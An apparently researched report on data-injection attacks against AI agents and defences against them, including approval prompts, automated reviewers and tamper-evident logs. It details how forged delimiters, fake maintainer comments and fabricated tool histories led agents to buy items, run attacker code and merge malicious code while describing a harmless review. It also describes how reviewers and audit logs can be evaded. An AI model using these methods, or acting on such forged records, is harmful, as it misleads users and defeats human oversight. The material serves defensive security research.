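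The purchase went through because the test shop offered one-click ordering. A second page asking for confirmation might have given the agent time to notice the attack. *Agent Data Injection*, an analysis by the Vietnamese technology company FPT IS, describes a later run in which the agent recognised the review as an attack after it had placed the order. The agent refused to click "OK", but that button only closed the receipt.

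ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, resisted the attack because it labels page elements with random codes such as "ref_4af2b1c9" instead of sequential numbers. An attacker who writes a review in advance can't know which code the "Buy now" button will have when somebody opens the page. The model could still treat the fake button as real, but its click would not reach the intended target. Random codes protect Atlas against only this kind of attack. Notebookcheck reports that at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Zenity Labs took over Atlas and four other AI browsers by different means, using ordinary content such as emails and calendar invitations.

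### A stranger's comment under a maintainer's name

The second demonstration used three coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In it, a developer has an error that people are discussing on a project's public GitHub page. Anyone can comment there, so the developer asks the agent to apply only the fix that the project's maintainer suggested. The agent fetches each comment with its author's name and role.

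The agents generally refuse to run commands suggested by unknown users. The attacker therefore posts a comment containing text that looks like a second comment, written by a maintainer. The fake comment recommends a command that looks like a fix but runs the attacker's code on the developer's computer.

The agents fetched comments with GitHub's command-line program or its MCP server, and the attack worked with both. In JSON, the fake comment began with imitated delimiters. In plain text, line breaks and bold type were enough to imitate how the tool displays an author.

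GitHub supplied the real author's name throughout, and a program could use it to protect the developer. Before the agent runs a command attributed to a maintainer, the program would find the comment that contains the command and read its author directly from GitHub's data, so the decision to trust the command would no longer depend on the model's reading of the page.

Choi and colleagues also got ChatGPT and Claude to name the wrong sender of an email. Claude Code, when connected to the chat service Slack, attributed an ordinary member's message to the channel's administrator. The harm in these tests was a false report. Someone using such an assistant to reconstruct an incident could blame the wrong colleague for a message, even though the original record is unchanged.

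### A code review the agent never carried out

A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, with a description by the person proposing it. In the third demonstration, the developer asked a coding agent to review a pull request and merge it into the project if it looked good. The agent normally fetches the description first and then the changed code.

The attacker wrote a description that imitated the second step, with a fake request from the agent for the code and a fake reply from the tool showing a small, harmless improvement. The real change added a malicious script to a login page. After fetching the description, the model mistook the fake exchange for its own earlier work. It reviewed the harmless code, found nothing wrong and merged the malicious change. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all failed this test, although each marks its tool calls differently.

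An attacker who forges the tool history can invent any earlier result, including a passed security check. The researchers did not test this on telemetry, but operations agents also act on a sequence of tool results. A log entry might imitate a database check that found no fault, and the agent might then skip the real check.

Agent software could catch this particular forgery by checking which tools it has called. It could block a merge until the tool that fetches the code has run for that pull request and returned the current version. The agent could then no longer skip the real code, though it might still overlook a subtle flaw in it.

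### The approval prompts in the demonstrations

The coding agents asked for permission before running commands, and Claude in Chrome asked before clicking. Choi and colleagues published the prompts from Claude's products:

| Action | What the user saw | What the user needed to know |
|---|---|---|
| Click in the shop | Claude wanted to click on the website | The click would press "Buy now" |
| Install a package | The command, with a note that the maintainer had suggested it | A stranger had suggested it |
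| Merge the pull request | The merge command and "Merge PR #6" | The agent had not read the real code |

The click prompt named neither the button nor the reason for clicking, so the user could not tell a harmless click from a purchase. The software's private table contained the real button, and if the prompt had used the label from that table, the user would have seen a request to press "Buy now", which few people would expect during a summary of reviews.

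The installation prompt was worse in one respect, because the agent included the attacker's false claim that the maintainer had recommended the package, which gave the developer an apparent reason to approve. The merge prompt omitted the agent's reasons, but the reasoning displayed in the session described the harmless change from the fake result. Both prompts accurately showed the command that would run, but they failed because the danger depended on who had suggested the package and what the pull request contained.

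Choi and colleagues conclude that confirmation alone could not prevent the attacks. They did not test this with users, so the share who would have approved is unknown. They add that a developer could detect the malicious code by checking the pull request outside the agent, but this would defeat the purpose of automating the review. That objection is much weaker for the forged comment, because a developer can open the discussion and see who wrote it in a few seconds, and still leave the rest of the work to the agent.

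FPT IS describes a different prompt for Claude in Chrome. It says the user approves a plan before the model reads the page, and the agent then acts without asking again. The product may have changed between the tests, or it may offer both modes. The plan could not have warned the user either, because the agent wrote it before encountering the fake button.

### How attackers learn the format

An attacker has to know how the agent formats its data to imitate a record convincingly. This was easy to find out for most of the targets. Nanobrowser's source code is public, and the coding agents displayed GitHub comments in the format they had received. The researchers recovered the page formats of Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Atlas by examining the software on their own computers.

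The format of tool histories was harder to learn because the company running the model assembles them on its servers. The researchers extracted it using jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. Jailbreaks don't always succeed, and Choi and colleagues consider this the most difficult case. FPT IS adds that a company's large and small models tend to share a format, so an attacker can extract it from whichever model is easier to jailbreak.

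Forging telemetry would often take an attacker less work. The log formats of common web servers and cloud services are public, and anyone can install the same software and look at its output. The way the agent wraps those logs might still be secret, but an attacker who only wants to add a fake log entry may not need to know it.

### Results on six models

Choi and colleagues first tested for the misreading without an agent that could take actions. They gave six models structured records and asked simple questions, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events a calendar contained. An attack succeeded if the answer contained the attacker's false data.

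Their 157 test cases covered emails, calendars, cloud files, GitHub issues and comments, paper reviews, and web pages. Most of the JSON records came from real services, with personal details removed. The paper reviews and web pages were artificial. The attacks succeeded this often:

| Model | JSON records | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
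| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

These percentages are consistent with 67 attacks on JSON records and 15 on web pages. With so few attacks, the differences between models on JSON could easily be due to chance. The gap on web pages is too large to be due to chance, since five of the 15 attacks would have succeeded against some models and all 15 against others.

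Web pages were probably easier to attack because the agents' page summaries don't escape delimiters. An attacker can therefore use the real delimiters instead of the imitations needed in JSON. When the researchers used inexact delimiters on web pages, GPT-5.2's failure rate fell from 100% to between 20.0% and 53.3%.

In the JSON tests, the tool delivered a valid record with one author, and the model found a second author in it. This contradicts FPT IS's argument that the flaw is not in the model, which "misunderstands nothing" and reads the structure it receives. The model also matters on web pages, where Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did much better than smaller models from the same families. But both still accepted the fake button in a third of the attacks, and GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-5-mini.

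### Why defences against planted commands failed

The second set of tests used complete agents in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace with email, Slack, banking and travel bookings. The researchers gave 96 ordinary tasks to an agent based on GPT-5.2 and wrote 108 data injection attacks. For comparison, they ran AgentDojo's 935 existing instruction injections.

Those 935 attacks almost never worked. They succeeded 0.2% of the time without an added defence and at most 0.7% with any of the defences. The data injections did far better:

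| Defence | How it works | Data injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | Relies on the model's own training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Scans incoming text for planted commands | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | A model judges whether each action fits the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plans the steps before reading outside data | 40.7% |
| Randomised field names | Adds a secret code to the name of each field | 28.7% |
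| CaMeL, no policy | Keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where data came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Limits what each tool may do | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Tracks indirect influence as well | 0% |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of attack. AgentDojo's instruction injections are public, and developers have had time to train models against them, while the data injections were new. A new instruction injection written for GPT-5.2 might succeed more than 0.2% of the time. Some of the successful data injections also produced only a false answer, which may do less harm than a wrong action.

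Prompt Guard flagged 326 of the 935 instruction injections and none of the 108 data injections. It is designed to detect commands that don't belong in the data, and a fake email with a plausible sender contains no such commands. Other guardrails missed AIOpsDoom's false explanations for much the same reason.

AlignmentCheck examines the agent's actions, so it would detect an agent that suddenly transferred money while summarising emails. In a data injection, however, the action fits the request. If the user asks the agent to apply a maintainer's fix, running the supposed maintainer's command looks correct. AlignmentCheck allowed 94 of the 108 attacks and sent the other 14 to a person for review. It identified the planted data as the problem in only one of those 14. For the other 13 it gave unrelated reasons, which Choi and colleagues expect would mislead the reviewer.

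Planning in advance protects an agent's list of steps but not the information used in them. For example, an agent might plan to find the latest invoice and pay the account named in it. If an attacker forges that invoice, the agent follows the same plan and pays the attacker.

Splitting the work between two models has a similar weakness. In CaMeL, one model chooses the tools and never sees untrusted text, while a second model without tools reads that text and extracts the values needed. Planted delimiters can make the second model extract the wrong sender or account number, which the first model then uses.

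### What randomised identifiers can protect

For JSON, the researchers randomise field names by adding a six-character code to each one, so that "sender" might become "sender_f7x9k2". They instruct the model to trust only fields with the right code. If the codes use only lower-case letters and digits, as in this example, there are about 2.2 billion possibilities, and the attacker has to write the injected text before the software chooses a code.

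In the six-model tests, this reduced the success rate of attacks on JSON from 31.3–43.3% to at most 3.0%. On web pages, random element codes stopped every attack when the attacker didn't know the code, but 60.0% to 100% of attacks succeeded when the attacker did. Against the four models that had sometimes resisted the fake button, attacks with the correct code succeeded more often than attacks with ordinary numbers had. The software therefore has to keep the codes secret and replace them regularly.

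On JSON, even attackers with the correct code succeeded at most 3.0% of the time. The added instruction may have made the models read the records more carefully. It also lowered some models' accuracy on records without an attack. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 81.2% to 74.1%, while GPT-5.2's barely changed.

The complete agent was harder to protect. With randomised field names, 28.7% of attacks still succeeded, and the agent completed 83.3% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without the defence. Most of the successful attacks added a fake item to a list that the agent processed as a whole. When asked for the total of all transactions, for example, the agent included a fake one even though its field names lacked the code. An operations agent that counts errors or failed logins could make the same mistake.

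Randomisation also needs named fields or numbered elements, so it can't protect Markdown or an ordinary line of log text, where an author or a service name is just a word in a certain position. The typed records that He and Yu propose for telemetry would make randomisation possible, but most existing applications write plain lines.

### The price of tracking, sandboxing and sanitising

Data-flow tracking labels each piece of data with its source and copies that label to anything derived from it. A policy can then forbid certain uses, such as sending money to an account number that came from the body of an email. The software checks the label before it makes the payment, so the policy applies even if the model treats the email as genuine.

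CaMeL's normal version blocked fewer attacks than it should have. Choi and colleagues found that it lost the labels when its second model extracted values from tool results, and they reported the bug to CaMeL's developers. The strict version, which also tracks indirect influence, stopped all 108 attacks. An email has indirect influence when it determines whether the agent sends a reply, even if it doesn't supply the reply's text.

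The strict version completed 36.5% of the ordinary tasks, less than half as many as the unprotected agent. A conventional program's code determines where each value goes, but Kim, Choi and Lee explain that every input to a language model can influence the output to some extent. A cautious tracker therefore has to treat much of the agent's work as untrusted, so it blocks actions the user wanted. That may be acceptable for an agent that can move money or change DNS records, but few people would keep using an everyday assistant that failed at almost two tasks in three.

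Sandboxing restricts the agent's actions directly. Progent checks the details of each tool call against a policy, and kept the agent's success on ordinary tasks at 81.4%. It blocked attacks whenever the policy covered the detail the attacker had falsified, but more than a fifth of attacks got through because no rule covered them. Somebody has to write and maintain precise rules for every tool, and Choi and colleagues know of no practical way to generate such rules automatically with high accuracy. An operations agent with a few narrow tools would need far fewer rules than a general assistant.

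Sanitising removes anything in the untrusted fields that could pass for a delimiter. In the six-model tests, this cut the attack success rate to at most 3.0% on JSON and 26.7% on web pages. But many characters can serve as fake delimiters, and removing them also damages web addresses and file paths. Accuracy without an attack fell from at least 81.2% to between 67.9% and 72.3% on JSON, and from at least 97.8% to between 67.2% and 80.6% on web pages.

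AIOpsShield replaces the whole field, so it doesn't have to choose which characters to replace. This doesn't work for a coding agent that has to read a comment to apply the fix in it.

The paper's overview of defences lists randomisation, sandboxing, data-flow tracking and sanitising as able to prevent data injection under certain conditions. In the tests of complete agents, only strict data-flow tracking prevented it. Randomisation is still a sensible first step for products with numbered elements, since it adds little overhead and attackers have no obvious way around it. For actions that are hard to reverse, an operator would need to add a check against a source that doesn't depend on the model's reading, such as the real author's name or the software's own list of tool calls.

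### Replies from the vendors

According to FPT IS, the researchers reported their findings to the companies in January 2026. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged them, but Nanobrowser did not respond. In July, Choi told The Hacker News that the team had "not been informed of any fix, whether shipped or planned".

That month, the team repeated the click attack on Claude in Chrome with two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and it still worked. This suggests that half a year of model progress had not removed the weakness, although the retest doesn't show whether the attack had become less reliable. Anthropic could add random element codes without waiting for a better model, because they would be a change to the browser software.

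FPT IS knows of no real attacks of this kind. The researchers have published their benchmarks so that others can test agents and defences. Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications, notes that the public files do not include working versions of the attacks on real products.

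## Approval prompts: what a reviewer sees when the record is false

Pasquini, Shah and Tenet all recommend that a person confirm an agent's riskier actions. Confirmation works only if the person can recognise a wrong action, and in several published attacks the approval prompt omitted or misstated what made the action dangerous. A reviewer who reads only the agent's account is also relying on the record that misled the agent.

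### When the second check repeats the first

A small calculation with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose that false records fool an agent in 20% of cases, and that a reviewer misses 20% of the agent's errors. If the reviewer's misses have nothing to do with what fooled the agent, the share of cases in which a wrong action gets through is

0.20 × 0.20 = 4%.

Now suppose the reviewer sees only the agent's summary, which names a plausible cause and a repair that fits it. The summary reads much the same whether the record was true or false, so even if the reviewer is as careful as before, they approve nearly every wrong repair, and nearly 20% of cases end badly. If the reviewer opens the original record half the time and otherwise trusts the summary, the share of cases that end badly is 0.20 × (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 1) = 12%.

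Adding reviewers doesn't help if they all read the same summary. Three independent reviewers would cut the 20% to 0.16%, but three who trust the same false summary would leave it close to 20%.

A company therefore needs to know how often its reviewers approve an action when a false record has fooled the agent. Their success at catching ordinary mistakes, such as a mistyped server name, may not predict this well.

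### How often people approve an agent's requests

No study of people reviewing agents appears to have used forged or injected records. The available studies measure how reviewers respond to ordinary requests or to errors that researchers inserted, so they provide only indirect evidence about how reviewers respond to forged or injected records.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% by August. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are routine. OpenAI reports that the automated reviewer in its coding agent Codex approves around 99% of the actions it examines. But Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which suggests they look harder at a plan than at a single command.

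A better measure is how many dangerous requests people catch. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

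The two checks were also not fully independent. People caught six (5%) of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer let through, and 15% of the commands it blocked. Some commands were evidently harder for both to catch, even though neither had read a false record.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic used the result to justify replacing the prompts. The size of the gap is still hard to dismiss. The test was in one way easier than reviewing a forged record, because the command looked dangerous, while a repair suggested by a forged record would usually look routine and come with a reason.

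People did better in Yan's (2026) study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these. They approved the other four in ten even though each prompt accurately described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

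Another group in Yan's study wrote rules in advance, setting each kind of action to "allow", "ask" or "never". They blocked less, choosing "ask" for 81% of their rules and then approving two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about.

Many prompts give less information than Yan's. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information, usually because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. One prompt was for approval to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

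Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, of whom 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was 61%. Respondents most often gave this kind of approval for access to the internet, outside services and connected tools, and much of the text that outsiders write reaches an agent through these same channels. These figures are self-reported, and respondents may have understated the habit.

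### Security analysts given a wrong verdict

The closest evidence on professionals comes from a randomised trial at Microsoft. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, had 167 security analysts sort emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group of 56 saw the verdict and reasons of Microsoft's triage agent, and a control group of 52 worked without it. (The other 59 had their emails in the agent's order but did not know about the agent.)

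The agent had judged all the emails correctly, so Bono created errors by reversing some verdicts and replacing the reasons with ones that fitted the email. Each analyst's queue of 25 emails contained one malicious email that the agent had supposedly judged harmless and one harmless email that it had supposedly judged malicious.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts who made the same error, with the agent | Analysts who made it without the agent |
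|---|---|---|
| Wrongly "not malicious" | 46% | 17% |
| Wrongly "malicious" | 54% | 48% |

The difference for threats that the agent called harmless is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference for false alarms could easily be. Part of the larger gap may come from the order of the emails, because analysts with the agent saw the supposedly malicious ones first.

The agent in this trial missed one malicious email in five, the same 20% as in the calculation above. If its verdict had not influenced the analysts, about 3.4% of malicious emails would have got past both the agent and the analyst (0.20 × 0.17). With the verdict in view, about 9.2% did (0.20 × 0.46). That is well below 20%, probably because every analyst could read the original email, look at screenshots of the pages it linked to, and open cleaned copies of its attachments. An analyst with only the agent's explanation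 would have had much less evidence.

Trusting the agent was usually reasonable. Bono told the analysts that its "not malicious" verdicts were 95% correct, and analysts who saw the verdicts classified 86% of the harmless emails correctly, compared with 65% for those who did not. A deliberate attack is harder to review than an occasional mistake because an attacker who can plant text in a record can choose which case the agent gets wrong, and the agent's accuracy elsewhere gives reviewers reason to trust that verdict too.

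Bono concludes that analysts gain little by checking emails the agent has called harmless, since they mostly agree with it. At the time of the trial, the product closed those emails without showing them to an analyst. But analysts who checked them in the trial caught 54% of the threats the agent had missed, and automatic closure would have caught none. Automatic closure may suit a company whose main problem is the volume of reports, but it is riskier where outsiders can influence the agent's verdict, as in the tests of security triage.

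There is little other research to compare with the trial. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes empirical studies of how trust signals affect analysts' decisions as "scant". Meanwhile, agents are taking over the work that would show an analyst the original records. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) studied a security centre where analysts repeatedly gathered evidence from several systems before deciding on an alert. The researchers built an assistant to gather the evidence and draft the report, and left the decision to the analyst. This saves repetitive work, but the analyst's decision is then only as independent as the evidence the assistant passes on.

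### An automated reviewer that can't read the log

In Claude Code's auto mode, now the default, a second model called the classifier reviews actions in the user's place. It usually reviews shell commands and requests to outside services, but skips most file reads and edits inside the project. A quick first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever was blocked.

Anthropic designed the classifier to receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes tool results, because hostile text usually arrives in them. If a file contains an instruction to send the user's passwords to a web address, the classifier doesn't receive the file's contents, but it does receive the tool call that would send the passwords, and can block it. According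 to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, current versions also give the classifier the project's standing instructions and leave out read-only lookups. A separate filter scans tool results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

This design addresses the dependence problem because a forged log entry can't mislead a reviewer that never reads it. When Anthropic also gave the classifier the explanations and tool results, it did worse on a test of overeager actions. Anthropic thinks a shorter transcript is easier to judge and includes less of the agent's framing.

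In March, Anthropic reported these errors for the two stages together:

| Test | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Blocked a harmless action | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Let it through | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Let it through | 5.7% |

With only 52 cases, the true rate behind the 17% could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as consent to overwrite the project's history.

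None of these tests used planted text, but a later evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs used it in 72 scenarios. None of 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded without the classifier, though, so the test provides almost no evidence of what the classifier adds. The effect of a reviewer was clearer in Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time without review and 5.83% with it. Successful attacks in these scenarios involved plainly harmful outcomes, such as fraud or stolen data. A reviewer might find a bad but ordinary-looking repair harder to spot.

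### What the missing context costs

The classifier can't determine where the agent got a detail. In Anthropic's example, an agent acts on "job abc123" when the user never mentioned that job. The agent may have found the name in a query or made it up. The classifier also couldn't confirm that a project's maintainer recommended a command. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for protection against planted text.

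Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested how much such context helps reviewers. They gave Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and recorded which actions each product's reviewer approved. The reviewers approved 54% to 93% of the actions that exceeded the permitted scope. They usually could not have known the scope, because 132 of the 143 actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool output. When the researchers added the rules to the request, the reviewers approved 8% to 26% of the actions that exceeded the scope.

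Reviewers couldn't reliably catch wrong job cancellations from the rules alone. The cancel command contains only a job number, and the job's owner appears in the output of an earlier query. In a common test with nine models, reviewers that had the rules but not the tool outputs missed 60% of the wrong cancellations, compared with 4% when they had the outputs.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the Codex reviewer typically sees tool outputs and the agent's updates as well as the exact request. This extra context lets the reviewer check who owns a job, but it can also contain an attacker's text. Yang and colleagues used only harmless requests without planted text, so their results show the benefit of the extra context but not the risk.

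### What an independent check needs

One solution is to give the reviewer the necessary facts from a source other than the agent or the suspect record. According to Anthropic, before Claude Code runs a command that would discard unsaved changes, it runs `git status` itself and tells the classifier whether there are any. The result comes from the project's files, so it doesn't depend on what the agent believes. Such facts seem to help. After Apollo Research attacked the classifier with artificial misbehaviour, Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

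The same idea applies to a human reviewer. Suppose an operations agent blames a fault on an outdated web server and proposes to install a new version from an unfamiliar package source. True details in the agent's report, like the version number in the AIOpsDoom trials, don't confirm that the old server caused the fault. The engineer reviewing the proposal needs three other things.

An approval prompt could include the original record and show where each part came from. If it displayed the log line and marked the username as text from an unknown visitor, the engineer could see that the diagnosis came from that text. For a fake error report, where the sender wrote everything, the label would have to cover the whole report. The labels have to come from software that tracks who can write to each field, since an agent that misread the record would probably mislabel it too.

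The engineer also needs a second source of evidence that the attacker can't write to. Another dashboard that draws on the same log doesn't count as one. The company's list of approved package sources would show whether the new one is approved, and a test request to the server would show whether it fails as recorded in the log.

Finally, the prompt has to show the exact action, including the address of the package source and what the command would change, not just "Upgrade the web server." The system must then run precisely what the engineer approved. Claude Code can refuse an action if another program changes the action's details after the review.

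People stop paying attention when approval prompts are frequent, so a company should reserve them for changes that are dangerous or hard to undo and use fixed rules for the rest. Claude Code's classifier already blocks several such changes by default, including running downloaded code, changing DNS records, and merging code that no person has approved. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which operations agents often propose.

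A company can measure whether its reviewers are independent by planting a harmless false record in a drill and counting how many approve the resulting action when they can see the original evidence and when they can't. Reviewers will still miss some false records, and somebody then has to reconstruct what the agent read and did. Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

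## Tamper-evident audit trails: what they prove about a record

After an incident, the logs are often an investigator's only evidence of what the agent read and did, and an intruder who could reach them may have edited them. A tamper-evident log lets the investigator detect such edits. It does little against the outsiders in most of the cases above, because they planted their text before the system stored it.

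### A chain of three entries

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody has a practical way to find a second text that matches it. In a hash chain, a program computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the previous fingerprint:

*h*<sub>i</sub> = H(*h*<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ *m*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *m*<sub>i</sub> is the text of entry *i*, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of text. The chain starts from a fixed value, *h*<sub>0</sub>. The fingerprints in this example are invented and much shorter than real ones:

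| Entry | Original text | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after a change to entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | admin logged in | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | admin downloaded the customer list | b94a | 2f60 |
| 3 | admin logged out | 05d2 | e813 |

Suppose an intruder rewrites the second entry as "admin opened the help page". The new text's fingerprint is 2f60, which doesn't match the stored b94a, so a check of the file reveals the change. A careful intruder would replace the stored fingerprint too. The third fingerprint depends on the second, so the intruder would also have to replace 05d2 with e813. The file would then look consistent, and only someone who had kept a copy of 05d2 where the intruder couldn't change it would notice. That value protects every entry before it, and it is short enough for a company to easily send to another organisation or print out.

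Now suppose nobody changes the log, but the second entry was false from the start because an outsider reported a crash that never happened. The program still computes that entry's fingerprint and uses it to compute the third, so every later check succeeds. The log still helps an investigator, who can be sure which false report the agent had in front of it. But a reviewer who sees "log verified" may take the crash as confirmed.

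### A key that changes with every entry

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, dealt with an intruder who takes over the machine that writes the log. An earlier version of the paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the steps. The machine starts with a secret key, *A*<sub>0</sub>, which a trusted machine elsewhere also knows. For each entry *j*, the logging machine then does three things:

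1. It computes the chain fingerprint, *Y*<sub>j</sub>.
2. It computes a check code, *Z*<sub>j</sub> = MAC(*A*<sub>j</sub>, *Y*<sub>j</sub>), which nobody can produce without the key *A*<sub>j</sub>.
3. It replaces the key with *A*<sub>j+1</sub> = H(*A*<sub>j</sub>) and permanently deletes the old one.

An intruder who arrives after entry 100 finds only the key for entry 101. They can't reverse the hash function to work out the earlier keys, so they can delete old entries but can't write convincing replacements. The trusted machine can recompute every key from *A*<sub>0</sub>, and it detects the deletion the next time the two machines communicate.

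Schneier and Kelsey note that once an intruder controls the machine, it will log whatever the intruder wants. Cryptography also can't prevent deletion, so that requires hardware that can't erase, such as a printer. They consider the scheme unnecessary if the logging machine always has a fast, reliable connection to the trusted machine, because it can send each entry there as soon as it writes it. For many companies that is easier, but it protects the records only if an intruder on the logging machine can't also log in to the trusted one.

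### Signatures and outside witnesses

Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2011) point out that logging schemes that use a shared secret key don't allow public verification. Anyone who holds the key can also forge check codes, so an outside investigator would have to trust the key holder.

A digital signature avoids this because the signer uses a private key and anyone can check the result with a public one. A signature on the latest fingerprint proves that the key's holder vouched for that exact history, but not that they vouched for no other. A dishonest company could sign two versions of its log and show one to its auditor and the other to a customer.

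In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach treat the log's operator as completely untrusted. People who submit entries receive signed fingerprints and pass them to outside auditors. The auditors compare the fingerprints and demand two kinds of proof from the operator. A membership proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. An incremental proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older one.

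Crosby and Wallach keep these proofs short by arranging the fingerprints in a tree, where each fingerprint covers the two below it. Suppose an auditor holds one signed fingerprint from when the log had three entries and another from when it had seven. The operator sends five fingerprints, covering entries 1–2, entry 3, entry 4, entries 5–6, and entry 7. The auditor recomputes the old signed value from the first two and the new one from all five. If both match, the auditor knows that the first three entries are the same in both versions without having read them. Proving that one event is present in a log of 80 million takes about 3 KB of data, while a simple hash chain might need 800 MB.

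The method works only if at least one auditor is honest and the auditors ask for proofs. An operator who knows that nobody will check an entry can change it without being caught.

Crosby and Wallach also acknowledge that a malicious client "could insert garbage". Their guarantee covers an entry only once it is in the log. The log can still help catch false entries if people who know the truth read it. Certificate Transparency uses this kind of tree, according to Nordberg's *Auditable logs?* (2014). It is a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers rely on to identify websites. A certificate issued to an impostor enters the log like any other, but the website's real owner can find it there and object.

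### Four properties of a record

A reviewer may want to know four different things about a record, and each needs its own kind of check:

| Property | What supports it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged since storage | A hash chain, with the latest fingerprint held out of the attacker's reach | The text was false when it arrived |
| Complete | Chained entries reveal deletions; test actions reveal events that the system fails to log | The system misses an event that nobody tested |
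| From the stated source | A signature made with a key that only this source holds | The source copied the text from someone else, or lost its key |
| True | Evidence that doesn't depend on the record | The other evidence is wrong too |

The web shop's error line could pass the first three checks and still mislead an agent, because the server's signature would also cover the stranger's text in the referrer field.

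Truth is the property that matters most for the agent's decision, and cryptography contributes least to it.

### Actions that leave no entry

A chain can reveal that somebody removed an entry, but not that the system failed to log an event. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio found such a gap in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's files. Normally, when a user asks Copilot to summarise a file, an audit log records that Copilot opened it. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes how a small change to the wording of the request made Copilot return the summary without that record. An employee could have used this to read confidential files before leaving for a competitor.

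Korman was trying to trigger the log entry to test a product when he noticed that it sometimes failed to appear. Ordinary users had therefore probably caused gaps by accident. Michael Bargury of Zenity had already pointed out the problem at the Black Hat conference in August 2024, as heise online's *AI assistant* also reports.

Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and told Korman that the full fix would be out on 17 August 2025. It applied the fix on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything, and it told Korman it had no plans to notify them. The fix couldn't restore the missing entries, and a customer who didn't know about the gap could have treated an empty search result as proof that nobody had opened a file.

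Katie Knowles of Datadog found a similar problem in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) reports that the tool failed to log four kinds of change that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have removed its login requirement, turned off the recording of its conversations and published the new version, all without an audit entry. They could then have questioned the agent anonymously about the company's data.

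Microsoft fixed all four by October 2025. In November, Knowles's team found two of them missing again. In March 2026, Microsoft said it couldn't reproduce the problem. A company that tested its logs only in October would have concluded that they were complete.

Knowles's team performed each documented action on a test agent, waited 24 hours and searched the log for the matching event. Any company could run this simple test regularly, especially after its supplier updates the product.

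### Who should write an agent's record

An agent's fluent account of its own work may be wrong. In the forged code review, the agents described a harmless change but merged a malicious one. Signing such an account would prove only that the agent wrote it, so an investigator should check it like any other source.

For this reason, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* assigns the job to the harness, the ordinary program that runs the agent's tools and assembles its prompts. The harness writes a hash-chained record each time information moves from one place to another, and stores it where the agent can't change it. The design covers eight such moments:

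| Moment | Part of what the harness records |
|---|---|
| A tool returns data | The source, trust label and fingerprint of each piece |
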